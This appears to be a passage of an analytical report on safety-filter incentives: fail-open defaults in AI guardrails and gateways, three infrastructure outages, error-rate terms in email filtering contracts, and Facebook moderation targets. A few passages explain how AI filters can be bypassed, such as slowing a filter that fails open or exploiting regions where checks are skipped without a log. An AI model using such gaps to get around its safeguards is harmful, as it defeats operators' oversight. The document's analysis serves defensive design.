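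Microsoft first advertised this weaker form of checking as a way to greatly reduce delay, and it has since become easier to get. In 2024 it was a preview open only to customers Microsoft had approved for modified filtering. Now all customers can use it, although the person who turns it on needs permission to change filtering policies in Microsoft's portal.

The change shows that the demand for speed can loosen checking, but it is weak evidence that a contract did so. Although the asynchronous mode could help Microsoft meet its speed guarantee, customers have to choose it, and Microsoft presents it as a benefit to users. Another contract term discourages its use, because Microsoft's promise to cover copyright claims may not apply if the filter flags copyrighted text after the user has received it.

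Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a similar choice for Bedrock Guardrails, the filter it sells with its AI models. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that scans every chunk of a response before the user sees it, and an asynchronous mode that sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once the scan finds a problem. The asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the user would already have it. The guide covers slow checks but not what happens if the guardrail itself breaks down.

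### Who fails open by default

Many companies put an AI gateway between their applications and the models they buy. The gateway often sends text to a filter that another company runs, so it needs a rule for when that filter doesn't reply.

The AISIX gateway has a setting called "fail_open" that controls whether requests go through when the filter can't check them. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, part of its documentation, the default used to let unchecked requests through, but since version 0.11.0 it has blocked them with a 422 error. The documentation recommends failing open only where availability matters more than enforcement. If a customer chooses to fail open, the gateway usually records why each request went unchecked, so the customer can set up an alert.

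Some companies may have changed policy unintentionally by upgrading their software, without a contract prompting the change. The new default applies to configuration files that leave the setting out, so an upgrade can switch a filter from failing open to failing closed. Another AISIX update could have the opposite effect. The setting previously did nothing for filters that look for keywords or personal data, so if a company had already set it to "true", the gateway would start letting through requests it couldn't read after the upgrade.

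Two other gateways also fail closed by default. WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation* describes an option to let requests continue when Microsoft's filtering service returns an error, but customers must turn it on. LiteLLM rejects a request by default if Google's Model Armor filter fails.

Google itself does the reverse when customers add Model Armor to its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the platform skips the filter and continues if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error. It also skips the filter in regions where Model Armor isn't available, so some traffic could go unchecked permanently even when nothing has failed. Google still reports errors if the customer lacks permission to use the filter or has exceeded a quota. It says the design provides "high availability during connection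 failures", an unusually direct statement of the motive, but doesn't mention an SLA.

A customer may not notice that Google has skipped the check. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that a successful answer doesn't prove the filter ran, and recommends turning on logging. But logging doesn't reveal every skipped check. If Model Armor isn't available in the same jurisdiction, some of Google's MCP servers, which let AI systems use outside tools and data, skip it, and Google Cloud writes no error or log.

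Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, for search and assistant applications, also uses this filter but lets the customer choose whether it fails open or closed. It fails closed by default.

The defaults partly fit the theory that uptime promises encourage failing open. Microsoft and Google promise uptime for their models and let requests through when the filter breaks, while the gateways, which many companies run themselves, mostly block requests. But a customer who adds a filter to a gateway has asked for checks, whereas Azure filters everyone by default, including customers who would rather get an unchecked answer than none. That could explain the difference even if uptime promises had no effect. Customer choice doesn't explain every case, though, because Model Armor fails open even though customers have to add it to Gemini. Uptime promises don't either, since AISIX's gateway used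 to fail open by default without any evident uptime promise.

### Three outages

In each of the following outages, a component meant to protect or control a system brought it down, and the operator published an account of the cause. None of these outages involved an AI safety filter.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, it sent out an update to help detect new kinds of attack. The update made the software try to read the 21st item in a list that contained only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the software read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. Windows crashed too, because the software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Earlier tests had missed the fault because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software had never needed to read it.

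The update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawing it didn't repair computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

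CrowdStrike added a check to stop the software reading past the end of the list, began releasing such updates in stages, and let customers decide when and where to install them. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* describes a further change, in which the software detects repeated crashes and moves the computer into a safe mode. If the computer then runs with less protection instead of not running at all, this is close to failing open, although CrowdStrike didn't describe its repairs that way.

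Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 started in Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to code added two weeks earlier for a new quota check. The code couldn't handle blank fields. When a policy with blank fields entered the system, Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere.

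Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. The largest regions took longer because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded a database. The incident lasted three hours, from 10:49 to 13:49 Pacific time, according to Google's preliminary statement in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). It affected Google Cloud, Google Workspace and many businesses that depend on them. GitLab, a software-hosting company, was affected for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025).

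Google then explicitly chose to fail open, promising to redesign Service Control so that it could still serve requests if one of its checks failed. In the report, Google expressed concern for customers and their trust but didn't mention service credits. Credits would have been a weak incentive anyway, since three hours of downtime is within the current Gemini contract's monthly allowance.

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 is the most useful comparison because the same fault affected different products differently. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and its bot-management system scores each request to help customers block automated visitors. A change to database permissions filled one of the system's files with duplicate entries. The system normally used about 60 entries, and the software that read the file failed when it exceeded a limit of 200. The failures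 began at 11:20 UTC (Cloudflare, 2025). Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06. It was the company's worst outage since 2019, and most of its core traffic stopped for part of that time.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one. The new version returned server errors, so requests that depended on the bot check failed closed. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

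Any filter that compares a score with a threshold needs a default value for when the score is missing. Cloudflare's old version used zero, which blocked requests because a low score there means "probably a bot". In an AI filter that estimates the probability of harm, zero would mean "certainly safe", so the same default would let unscored requests through.

In its report, Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as carefully as it checks customers' input, add more switches for turning features off everywhere, and review how each part of its traffic software behaves when something goes wrong. It didn't promise to fail open. These switches let an engineer turn off a broken filter by hand so that traffic can pass, which is slower than doing it automatically but leaves the decision to a person.

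These outages also make running two copies of the filter, as suggested earlier, look less promising. Google and Cloudflare both had many copies of the component that failed, and the bad data reached all of them. Spare copies help when one machine fails, but not when every copy receives the same faulty update. Releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike now does, deals with that problem more directly.

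### When failing closed is better

The security argument for failing closed begins with attackers' ability to choose when to act. The calculation above used an ordinary day's rate of one harmful request in a thousand unchecked requests. If attackers noticed that the filter was down, that share could rise quickly. If it reached one in ten, failing closed would be cheaper once a miss cost the vendor about nine times as much as a wrong block, down from 1,000 times.

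Attackers might also cause the breakdown. If a filter lets traffic through whenever it runs out of time, anyone who can slow it down can get past it. Microsoft's documentation doesn't mention such an attack on Azure, but the rule makes one possible. It can also be hard to tell an attack from an accident at the time. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected that their outage was an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on separate systems, coincidentally went down at the same time, and a rule that automatically lets traffic through would have even less information to go on than they did.

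A failure is also easier to notice when the filter fails closed. Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes because requests were failing around the world. When a filter fails open, customers keep getting answers and don't complain, so the fault can last much longer. The estimate of 1,000 unchecked requests per million assumes that the vendor repairs the filter as quickly as it would repair the model. If the filter were down for a day each month because nobody noticed, more than 33,000 requests per million would go unchecked.

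The best choice also depends on what the component protects. Cloudflare Access, which controls who can log in to companies' internal applications, failed closed during the November outage. Most users couldn't log in, but nobody whose login failed reached the application, which was clearly better than letting everyone in. Failing open makes more sense for a quota check, because a few hours without one may only require the operator to supply some extra capacity.

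If a filter for rude language fails open for an hour, some users may see rude language, but the harm could be impossible to undo if a filter for biological weapons fails open. A vendor could therefore let the rude-language filter fail open and make the weapons filter fail closed. AISIX allows this by giving each filter its own setting, while Azure's documented rule doesn't distinguish between categories of harm.

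Failing closed can also weaken security if people find a way around the outage. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask themselves after the Cloudflare failure, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone had set up new connections "just for now". Employees whose filtered AI system stops working could similarly turn to a chatbot with weaker filters, or none, in which case some of the 1,000 requests that the company's own filter stopped would be sent there instead.

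A vendor can sometimes avoid the choice. Cloudflare ended the worst of its outage by restoring an earlier version of the faulty file, and a vendor could have its filter do this automatically. It could also send unchecked requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with many flagged ones. The customer would still get an answer with a 200 status code, so the vendor would keep its uptime promise without exposing its strongest model. This is safe only if the weaker model can do little harm without a filter, and the vendor needs enough spare capacity to run it for everyone at once.

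## Email filtering contracts that pay for both kinds of error

Some companies that filter email for businesses promise specific error rates and give the customer a credit if the filter misses too much spam or blocks too much legitimate mail. Microsoft does this in an appendix to its December 2025 service-level agreement. In the same agreement, it promises only uptime and speed for AI models.

### Microsoft's three promises

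The appendix covers Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, and Exchange Online Protection, the filter that Microsoft includes with it and also sells separately. Microsoft promises to catch at least 99% of incoming spam and to block known viruses. It also promises to mistake no more than one legitimate business email for spam per 250,000 emails processed. The credits for breaking these promises are percentages of the month's fee.

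| Promise | What goes wrong | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Spam caught | Below 99% for more than a quarter of the month | 25% |
| | Below 99% for more than half the month | 50% |
| | Below 99% for the whole month | 100% |
| Legitimate mail wrongly blocked | More than 1 in 250,000 emails | 25% |
| | More than 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| | More than 1 in 100 | 100% |
| Known viruses blocked | A virus infects the customer | 25%, once a month at most |

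A customer can therefore get the whole month's fee back for a bad filter, whereas Microsoft's largest uptime credit for AI models is 25%, even if the models never respond. But if one incident breaks several promises, the customer can claim for only one, and Microsoft normally gives one credit per service per month. So if the filter misses too much spam all month, Microsoft owes nothing more under the contract for also blocking legitimate mail.

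Microsoft's virus promise covers only known viruses, meaning those that widely used commercial scanners can detect and that Microsoft can detect throughout its own network. Microsoft owes no credit if it delivers an infected email but helps the customer remove it before it infects anything. The promise does not cover phishing, in which a message tricks the reader into giving away a password or money.

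### A thousand misses for each wrong block

Suppose a company receives 10 million emails in a 30-day month, of which 4 million are spam. Microsoft can miss 1% of the spam, or 40,000 messages, but can wrongly block only 40 legitimate ones. The contract therefore tolerates a thousand misses for each false positive. The ratio depends on s, the share of all mail that is spam:

misses allowed per wrong block = (0.01 × s) / (1 / 250,000) = 2,500 × s

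If only a tenth of the mail were spam, the ratio would be 250 to one.

In the first section's AI example, the strict setting was worth choosing only if a miss did more harm than about 90 wrong blocks. Here the wrong block is weighted more heavily. If it really did a thousand times as much harm as a miss, the vendor should block a message only when it is at least 99.9% sure the message is spam. That is reasonable for email, since people can delete spam in a second, while a blocked message may be a large order that the recipient never hears about.

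However, the thousand-to-one ratio compares what the contract allows, not what each error costs Microsoft. If the customer pays $10,000 a month, the 41st wrong block costs Microsoft $2,500, the next 959 cost nothing, and the 1,001st costs another $2,500.

Microsoft owes money for missed spam only if the daily catch rate is below the promised level for more than a quarter of the month, which means at least eight days in a 30-day month. If spam arrives evenly, the filter could miss all of it for seven days, letting through about 933,000 messages, and Microsoft would owe nothing. If the filter instead caught 98.9% on eight days and everything on the other 22, it would miss fewer than 12,000 messages and Microsoft would owe $2,500.

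This makes it cheap for Microsoft to let the spam filter fail open. If the filter breaks for a day and Microsoft delivers the mail unchecked, that day alone doesn't entitle customers to a credit, whereas messages delayed by more than ten minutes can count against an uptime promise. Customers might not get a credit even if a virus got through, because the virus promise applies only to messages that the virus filter scanned. Microsoft doesn't state in the contract whether the spam filter fails open or closed.

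### How the exclusions favour the junk folder

According to Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes*, the filter checks the sender's reputation first and rejects most spam at that point. It then scans for malware, applies the customer's own rules and analyses the content. Depending on the customer's settings, it can send what it identifies as spam to the junk folder or to quarantine, a separate store for suspicious mail.

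Legitimate mail can get stuck at any of these points, but Microsoft's false-positive promise covers few of them. It excludes mail stopped by reputation checks or policy rules and mail delivered to the junk folder, so it mainly covers legitimate mail that the content filter quarantines as spam. Microsoft said in an older blog post that its Office 365 filters sent spam to the junk folder by default. A customer who kept that setting might almost never see an error that counts as a false positive under the contract.

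In the same post, Microsoft said that it counted mail sent to the junk folder as caught, and complained that outside testers counted it as missed. If the spam promise works the same way, sending a doubtful message to junk can't count against Microsoft, because the message is a catch if it is spam and isn't a false positive if it is legitimate. A filter that sent every email to junk would then keep both promises, but Microsoft would soon lose its customers.

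The exclusion makes sense because recipients can still find a message in the junk folder, but they never receive a rejected one. The AI equivalent would be to exempt requests that the vendor sends to a weaker model instead of refusing. That would encourage vendors to reroute doubtful requests, but it would also leave uncounted the harm to customers whose work the weaker model can't do.

Reputation checks make the thousand-to-one ratio less certain too. The spam promise covers only messages that Microsoft's service has processed, and it isn't clear whether that includes mail rejected because of the sender's reputation. If reputation checks stop 3 million of the 4 million spam messages, and those messages are left out of both totals, the filter can miss 10,000 of the remaining million spam messages and wrongly block 28 emails, or about 360 misses for each wrong block. Including the rejected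 messages would make the spam promise much easier to keep, because these obvious cases would count as caught.

Microsoft also excludes email that is mostly not in English from both promises. For a company that works in Thai, the contract gives Microsoft no reason to reduce either kind of error.

### What other vendors promise

Broadcom's *Symantec Email Security.cloud Saas Listing* (2025) promises to catch 99% of spam and to misidentify no more than 0.0003% of emails, or about one in 333,000. Spambrella's *Service Level Agreement (SLA)* (2024), for a service that runs in Proofpoint's data centre, also promises to catch 99%, with one false positive per 350,000 emails. Mimecast's *Service Levels and Support Description (for Managed Service Providers)* (2024) allows 2% of spam to get through, but only one false positive per million emails.

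The table applies these limits to the same 10 million emails. Mimecast doesn't say what its 2% is a percentage of, so the table is based on the assumption that it means 2% of spam.

| Vendor | Missed spam allowed | Wrong blocks allowed | Misses per wrong block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 40,000 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Broadcom | 40,000 | 30 | About 1,300 |
| Spambrella | 40,000 | 28 | About 1,400 |
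| Mimecast | 80,000 | 10 | 8,000 |

All four contracts allow far more misses than wrong blocks, but they differ in how they count consecutive bad days. Mimecast's credit for missed spam starts at 10% for two or three consecutive days above the limit and reaches 40% at ten days. A filter that failed every other day, for a total of 15 days, would earn a Mimecast customer no credit, while Microsoft's terms would give a 25% credit.

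The contracts also create opposite incentives for email in languages other than English. For email written mostly in double-byte characters, which Chinese, Japanese and Korean use, Broadcom lowers its spam-capture promise to 95% but keeps the same limit on false positives, which favours a laxer filter. Spambrella excludes mostly non-English email from its false-positive promise but not from its spam-capture promise, which favours a stricter one. A Japanese business could therefore receive more spam with Broadcom and lose more legitimate email with Spambrella, although the two vendors' headline promises are almost the same.

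Broadcom's remedy is weak. It gives customers extra days of service instead of money, up to 28 days a year. The formula for those days refers only to hours of downtime, so it is unclear how many a customer would get for too many false positives. Broadcom also accepts no liability for losses caused by missed spam or wrongly blocked mail. Its separate promise to deliver 100% of email excludes anything the filter intercepts, so it doesn't cover wrongly blocked mail.

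The vendor usually decides whether it has kept its promise, using evidence from the customer. Microsoft's customers accept that classifying spam is "subjective" and that Microsoft will make a "good faith estimation" of both error rates. Broadcom's customers must report a suspected mistake within five days of receiving the email. A company trying to prove 41 wrong blocks would have to find them among nearly 4 million blocked messages. Missed spam is easier to find because it is in people's inboxes, but the company in the example above would need more than 10,000 such messages, spread over eight days.

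Spambrella's calculated catch rate depends on how many misses customers report. Its formula divides the spam the filter caught by the sum of that spam and the reported misses. Suppose the filter catches 3.9 million of the 4 million spam messages, or 97.5%. If users report one miss in twenty, the formula gives 99.9%. The result falls below the promised 99% only if they report more than about 39% of the misses.

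### Whether the limits change the filter

Broadcom's published results are far better than its contract requires. According to its *Performance Against Service Level Targets* (2025), the filter caught at least 99.999% of spam in every month from April 2024 to March 2025. Its false-positive rate was between 0.000003% and 0.000006%, at least 50 times lower than the limit. At the worst monthly rate for each error, the filter would miss about 37 spam messages and wrongly block fewer than one of our 10 million emails.

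If these figures are right, the contract can hardly determine the threshold. Broadcom could make the filter much stricter or much laxer without owing most customers anything, so the pressure to do better must come from elsewhere, probably from competition for customers. The actual balance between the errors is also very different from the contract's. Based on the published results, the example company would see about 30 to 120 misses for each wrong block, compared with the 1,300 that the contract allows.

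The results may overstate the filter's accuracy, though. Broadcom doesn't explain how it finds the errors, and if it relies on customers to report them, it will miss many. If customers reported only one missed spam message in a thousand, the true catch rate in the worst month would be about 99.1%, barely above the promised rate. The figures also aren't broken down by customer, but Broadcom owes credits to individual customers, some of whom may have had much worse months.

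### What AI vendors promise instead

No vendor of AI safety filters appears to promise a filtering error rate in a published contract. For Azure AI Services, Microsoft promises only that 99.9% of requests won't return an error code. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* counts a request as failed only if it returns a 500 error. Large customers may have negotiated filtering error rates privately.

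Other threat-detection products have similar contracts. AWS's *Amazon Fraud Detector Service Level Agreement* (2022) promises uptime but doesn't guarantee that the service will catch a given share of fraud. Google Cloud's *Service Level Agreement* for Security Command Center, which looks for security problems in customers' cloud systems, promises 99.9% uptime and no detection rate. Some email security contracts also omit error rates. Cisco's *Service Level Agreement* for Armorblox, for example, promises 99.9% availability.

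Some guardrail sellers advertise that they detect 95% to 98% of attacks or more, according to the AI security company Mindgard. It warns that such figures mean little unless the buyer knows which attacks the test included and whether it measured false positives. The figures are marketing claims, and a customer gets no credit if they are wrong.

*Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from Splunk, which sells monitoring software, recommends keeping the combined false-positive rate of all guardrails below 2%. It notes that errors accumulate when a developer chains filters. If five filters each wrongly block 10% of legitimate traffic, together they block 41%. Even a 2% rate would wrongly block 120,000 of the example company's 6 million legitimate emails, 3,000 times Microsoft's limit. The 0.05% rate that Anthropic reported for its two-stage classifier would wrongly block 3,000, still 75 times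 the limit.

### What would have to change for AI filters

The customer and the vendor would first need to agree on what counts as a mistake. Broadcom defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, so the label depends largely on how the message was sent. Whether a question about a virus is dangerous depends more on who is asking and why, since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist could type the same words. An AI contract could let the vendor decide in good faith, as Microsoft's email contract does, but the promise would then be worth less to the customer. It could instead have independent reviewers label a random sample of requests.

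Microsoft's virus promise might be easier to copy, because it relies on what widely used scanners can already detect. An AI vendor could promise to block every attack on a published list of prompts known to get around filters. The promise would cover little if attackers could get through by rewording a listed prompt. Email filters have the same problem with altered viruses, and Microsoft described matching the active part of a malicious file as well as the exact file.

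Error rates are also harder to measure when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one in a thousand requests to an AI service is harmful, and the filter catches 99% of the harmful ones. About one in 100,000 of the requests that get through is then harmful, so reviewers who read 100,000 of them would expect to find one miss. In the email example, a filter that caught 99% of spam would leave about 660 spam messages in every 100,000 delivered.

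Email recipients report spam because they don't want it, but a person who gets a dangerous answer from an AI model usually wanted it and has no reason to complain. AI users do notice wrong blocks at once, whereas email recipients may never notice them. If an AI contract relied on customers' reports, the vendor would therefore receive many reports of false positives and very few of false negatives, and would have a reason to loosen the filter even if the contract put a price on both.

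Email vendors can also check delivered mail for threats they missed. According to Microsoft's older post, once the company identified a malicious attachment, it searched earlier mail for copies that had got through. It also kept rescanning attachments for seven days after delivery. Searching for copies works because attackers send the same file to many people. AI vendors can search their logs for similar requests, but a harmful request that one person wrote once may have no copies.

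Test prompts could avoid some of these problems. Spambrella already measures delivery times by sending test emails through its system. An AI vendor or an outside auditor could similarly measure a filter's catch rate by mixing known harmful prompts into ordinary traffic. The auditor would have to keep changing the prompts, or the vendor could train the filter to recognise them without making it better at stopping real attacks. The contract would also have to exclude prompts that customers wrote themselves to earn a credit, as Microsoft's virus promise excludes deliberate infections.

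The limits would have to suit AI traffic. Microsoft's email terms would allow 100 misses and 40 wrong blocks in those 10 million requests, or 2.5 misses for each wrong block, because so few of the requests are harmful. Neither filter setting in the first section could meet those terms, since the strict one caught 95% of harmful requests and the loose one 85%. The vendor would owe a full refund every month with either setting, so it would have no contractual reason to prefer one.

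Finally, a credit would have to be roughly proportionate to the harm. That is plausible for spam, since a month's fee may well cover the time people spent deleting it. It is doubtful for computer viruses, because a customer paying $10,000 a month would get $2,500 from Microsoft or $5,000 from Mimecast for an infection that might halt the whole business. If an AI filter missed a request about biological weapons, a credit would make no sense, because the money would go to the customer and the victims would be strangers.

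A vendor could reasonably offer credits for both wrong blocks and misses in a filter for insults or spam. In a filter for weapons requests, a customer could measure wrong blocks and demand credits for them, but could not reliably count the misses or set a sensible price on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument suggests that such a contract should offer credits for neither, because paying only for wrong blocks would give the vendor a reason to let more dangerous requests through.

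## Accuracy targets in outsourced content moderation

For years Facebook paid outsourcing firms to decide which posts to remove, and it set them an accuracy target. The published contracts for AI filters have no such target. Facebook's auditors checked a small sample of each reviewer's decisions and counted how often they agreed with them. This rewarded reviewers for guessing what an auditor would do, although the target looked neutral between strict and lax moderation because a wrong removal and a missed violation each counted as one error.

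### How Facebook bought moderation

A legal deadline helped create the outsourced moderation business, according to a 2021 New York Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times as *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*. In 2007 Facebook settled with New York's attorney general by agreeing to take down pornographic posts within 24 hours of a user flagging them, and the work soon overwhelmed its staff. Outsourcing was cheaper than hiring, and it let Facebook expand or shrink quickly in places where it had no office. From 2012 it used at least ten firms. The largest, the consultancy Accenture, employed more than a third of Facebook's 15,000 reviewers under contracts for moderation and other services worth at least $500 million a year.

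Cognizant, another large contractor, signed a two-year, $200 million contract in 2017, according to the Washington Examiner's *Report reveals desperate working conditions of Facebook moderators*. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) gives the fullest account of how Facebook scored the work. Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees at Cognizant's site in Phoenix, Arizona. One reviewer there, whom Newton calls Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of those decisions at random, a second Cognizant employee reviewed them, and Facebook staff audited part of that review. This process produced an accuracy score.

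Miguel had no quota, but he reviewed up to 400 posts on some days, and managers asked for an explanation if his count fell into the 200s. He could ask a more experienced colleague about a difficult post, but that took time. Managers were therefore measuring speed as well as agreement, and thinking carefully about a hard case could lower his count without improving his agreement score.

### The targets and the scores

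Facebook set a 95% accuracy target for Cognizant's moderation site in Phoenix. Cognizant never held that level for a sustained period. Its score was usually in the high 80s or low 90s, and was about 92% in early 2019.

A second report by Newton, published that June, gave a higher target for Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida. Packt Hub's summary of the report describes 98% accuracy as a term of Cognizant's contract, and according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, the site regularly fell short of it. Facebook may have raised the target between the two reports, or the two figures may measure different things. Accenture's reviewers said they could lose their jobs if they made mistakes more than 5% of the time, which matches the lower target.

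For a reviewer who makes 1,500 decisions a week, a 95% accuracy target allows 75 disagreements with the auditors and a 98% target allows 30. A score of 92% means 120 disagreements.

The samples were also too small to measure one person's accuracy in one week. If auditors check 55 decisions, a reviewer meets the target with two disagreements (96.4%) but misses it with three (94.5%). A reviewer who agrees with the auditors 95% of the time on average would still miss the target in about 52% of weeks by chance, while one who agrees 92% of the time would meet it in about 17% of weeks. Averaging over several months would remove most of this noise, but the reviewers Newton met worried about a few errors a week.

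Much of the burden of a low score fell on individual reviewers, whose jobs were at risk if they scored below 95%. Cognizant offered coaching and a remedial programme first, but three former moderators said that this was often a pretext for getting rid of people. Cognizant kept the work even though it repeatedly missed the target. It gave up content moderation in 2019 after Newton's reporting on low pay and psychological harm, losing at least $240 million in revenue and 6,000 jobs. Bad publicity seems to have mattered more than anything Facebook could have charged Cognizant for inaccuracy.

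### Predicting the auditor

"Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel told Newton. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct.

A reviewer who wants to keep the job should therefore remove a post if they think the auditor is more than 50% likely to remove it. The reviewer's own view matters only as a clue to the auditor's. The two views often match because both people apply the same rules, but they differ when the rules are unclear or the auditor has a known habit.

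Moderators could also raise their scores by appealing against an error, which they called "getting the point back" and which could correct a real mistake by the auditor. One auditor said that moderators had waited for him in the car park and threatened to beat him up. Such threats can raise a score without improving any moderation decision.

Cognizant's managers discouraged asking Facebook what its rules meant, apparently because they feared annoying the client, even though the answers should have helped everyone. When the rules didn't clearly cover images of erotic choking, a team leader invented a test based on whether the fingers pressed into the skin. If reviewers and Cognizant's auditors both followed that test, they would agree perfectly even if Facebook had wanted a different standard. Facebook's audit of the auditors could catch this only in the part of the sample that it checked.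 At Accenture, reviewers who took questions directly to Facebook risked a reprimand, according to one former moderator, though Facebook said that anyone could escalate concerns.

Whether all this favours removal depends partly on how reasons were scored. A reviewer who correctly removed a post but chose the wrong reason still lost the point, whereas leaving a post up presumably required no reason. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 35% chance that the auditor will remove a post for hate speech, a 25% chance that the auditor will remove it for bullying, and a 40% chance that the auditor will leave it up. The reviewer is more likely to match the auditor by leaving the post up (40%) than by removing it as hate speech (35%), even though the total chance of removal is 60%.

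The mix of posts also gives reviewers a reason to approve by default. A policy manager in Phoenix told Newton that most of what reviewers saw was mild. If 90% of the posts in a queue broke no rule, a reviewer who approved everything without looking would score 90%, close to what the whole site achieved. Managers would probably notice a reviewer who never removed anything, but it would be hard to detect one who approved only some posts without looking.

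Auditors' leanings could easily outweigh both effects. United Nations investigators had criticised Facebook for helping to spread hate speech in Myanmar, and others had mocked it for removing a passage from the Declaration of Independence. If Facebook's staff responded to such criticism by marking more or fewer posts as violations, reviewers would have to do the same or lose points. The accuracy target therefore mainly made the contractor match Facebook's preferred strictness. The target itself probably biased reviewers slightly towards leaving doubtful posts up, but Newton's scores combine wrongful removals with missed violations, so they can't confirm this.

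### A law that fined only one kind of error

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) was much less balanced. From 2018 it required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Companies that broke its rules faced fines of up to €50 million, but the law set no fine for removing a lawful post.

The first section's cost model predicts over-removal. If the risk of a fine makes leaving up an illegal post ten times as costly as removing a legal one, a platform should remove posts that are only about 9% likely to be illegal. A short deadline strengthens the effect, because a platform that runs out of time to check a post can avoid the fine by removing it.

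But the fines were for systematic failures, not single wrong decisions, so the expected cost of one missed post may have been small. In 2019, German authorities fined Facebook €2 million on the charge that it had under-reported the complaints it received.

The clearest evidence that platforms remove lawful material under legal pressure predates NetzDG and concerns copyright. Sjoera Nas's *The Multatuli Project* (2004) describes a test by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. The group posted a text from 1871, long out of copyright, with ten Dutch internet providers and then complained about it under a false identity. Seven took it down. The test shows that a baseless complaint can get lawful material removed, but ten small cases under a different law don't establish how Facebook behaved in Germany.

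William Echikson and Olivia Knodt (2018), in *Germany's NetzDG*, found little sign in the platforms' own reports for the law's first six months that they were removing posts first and reviewing them later. Facebook took down 21.2% of the 1,704 posts users reported under the law, and Twitter 10.8% of roughly 265,000. Platforms that removed everything doubtful would probably have had higher rates. However, removal rates don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful. The platforms also checked posts against their own worldwide rules, so some removals that the law encouraged may not appear in these figures.

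*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, tracked which comments disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Legal experts judged that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, depending on the country and platform, with the highest figure for Facebook in Germany.

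Lawful comments made up 99.7% of those deleted in Germany, but these deletions were not necessarily all mistakes caused by NetzDG. Page owners and commenters can also delete comments, and platforms ban plenty of lawful material, such as spam. In Sweden, which had no equivalent law, about 95% of the deleted comments were lawful. The German share was at most about five percentage points higher, and many differences between the two countries could explain that gap.

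These studies suggest that one-sided penalties can cause over-removal, but nobody has shown that NetzDG caused much of it. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which largely replaced the German law in 2024, requires platforms to give reasons for removals and let users contest them. This gives platforms at least some reason to avoid wrong removals.

### Meta raises its threshold

In January 2025 Meta chose to loosen its automated filters. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said they would need much higher confidence before removing a post, and accepted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, the filters would also concentrate on serious violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and Meta would review lesser ones only after a user reported them.

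Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half in the first quarter of 2025 (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*) and by more than 75% by the second (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*). It also reported that weekly mistakes worldwide were down by more than 90% by the third quarter (Particle.news, *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*).

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content, and precision, the share of removals that were correct, at above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. Meta removes only a small part of what people post, so wrongful removals can be rare among all content even if perhaps one removal in ten is an error. Particle.news reports at least 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, or about 570,000 a day in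 total.

SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Removal figures support this, with the worldwide total falling from nearly 2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to about 1.6 billion in the next, according to Particle.news' *Meta's Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*. At the same error rate, mistakes would have fallen by a third, as removals did. They fell by half, so accuracy seems to have improved as well, though the figures for mistakes cover only the United States.

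The effect on harmful content is less clear. Meta measures prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to posts breaking its rules, and reported little change in most categories. But violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025, and Meta attributed this partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

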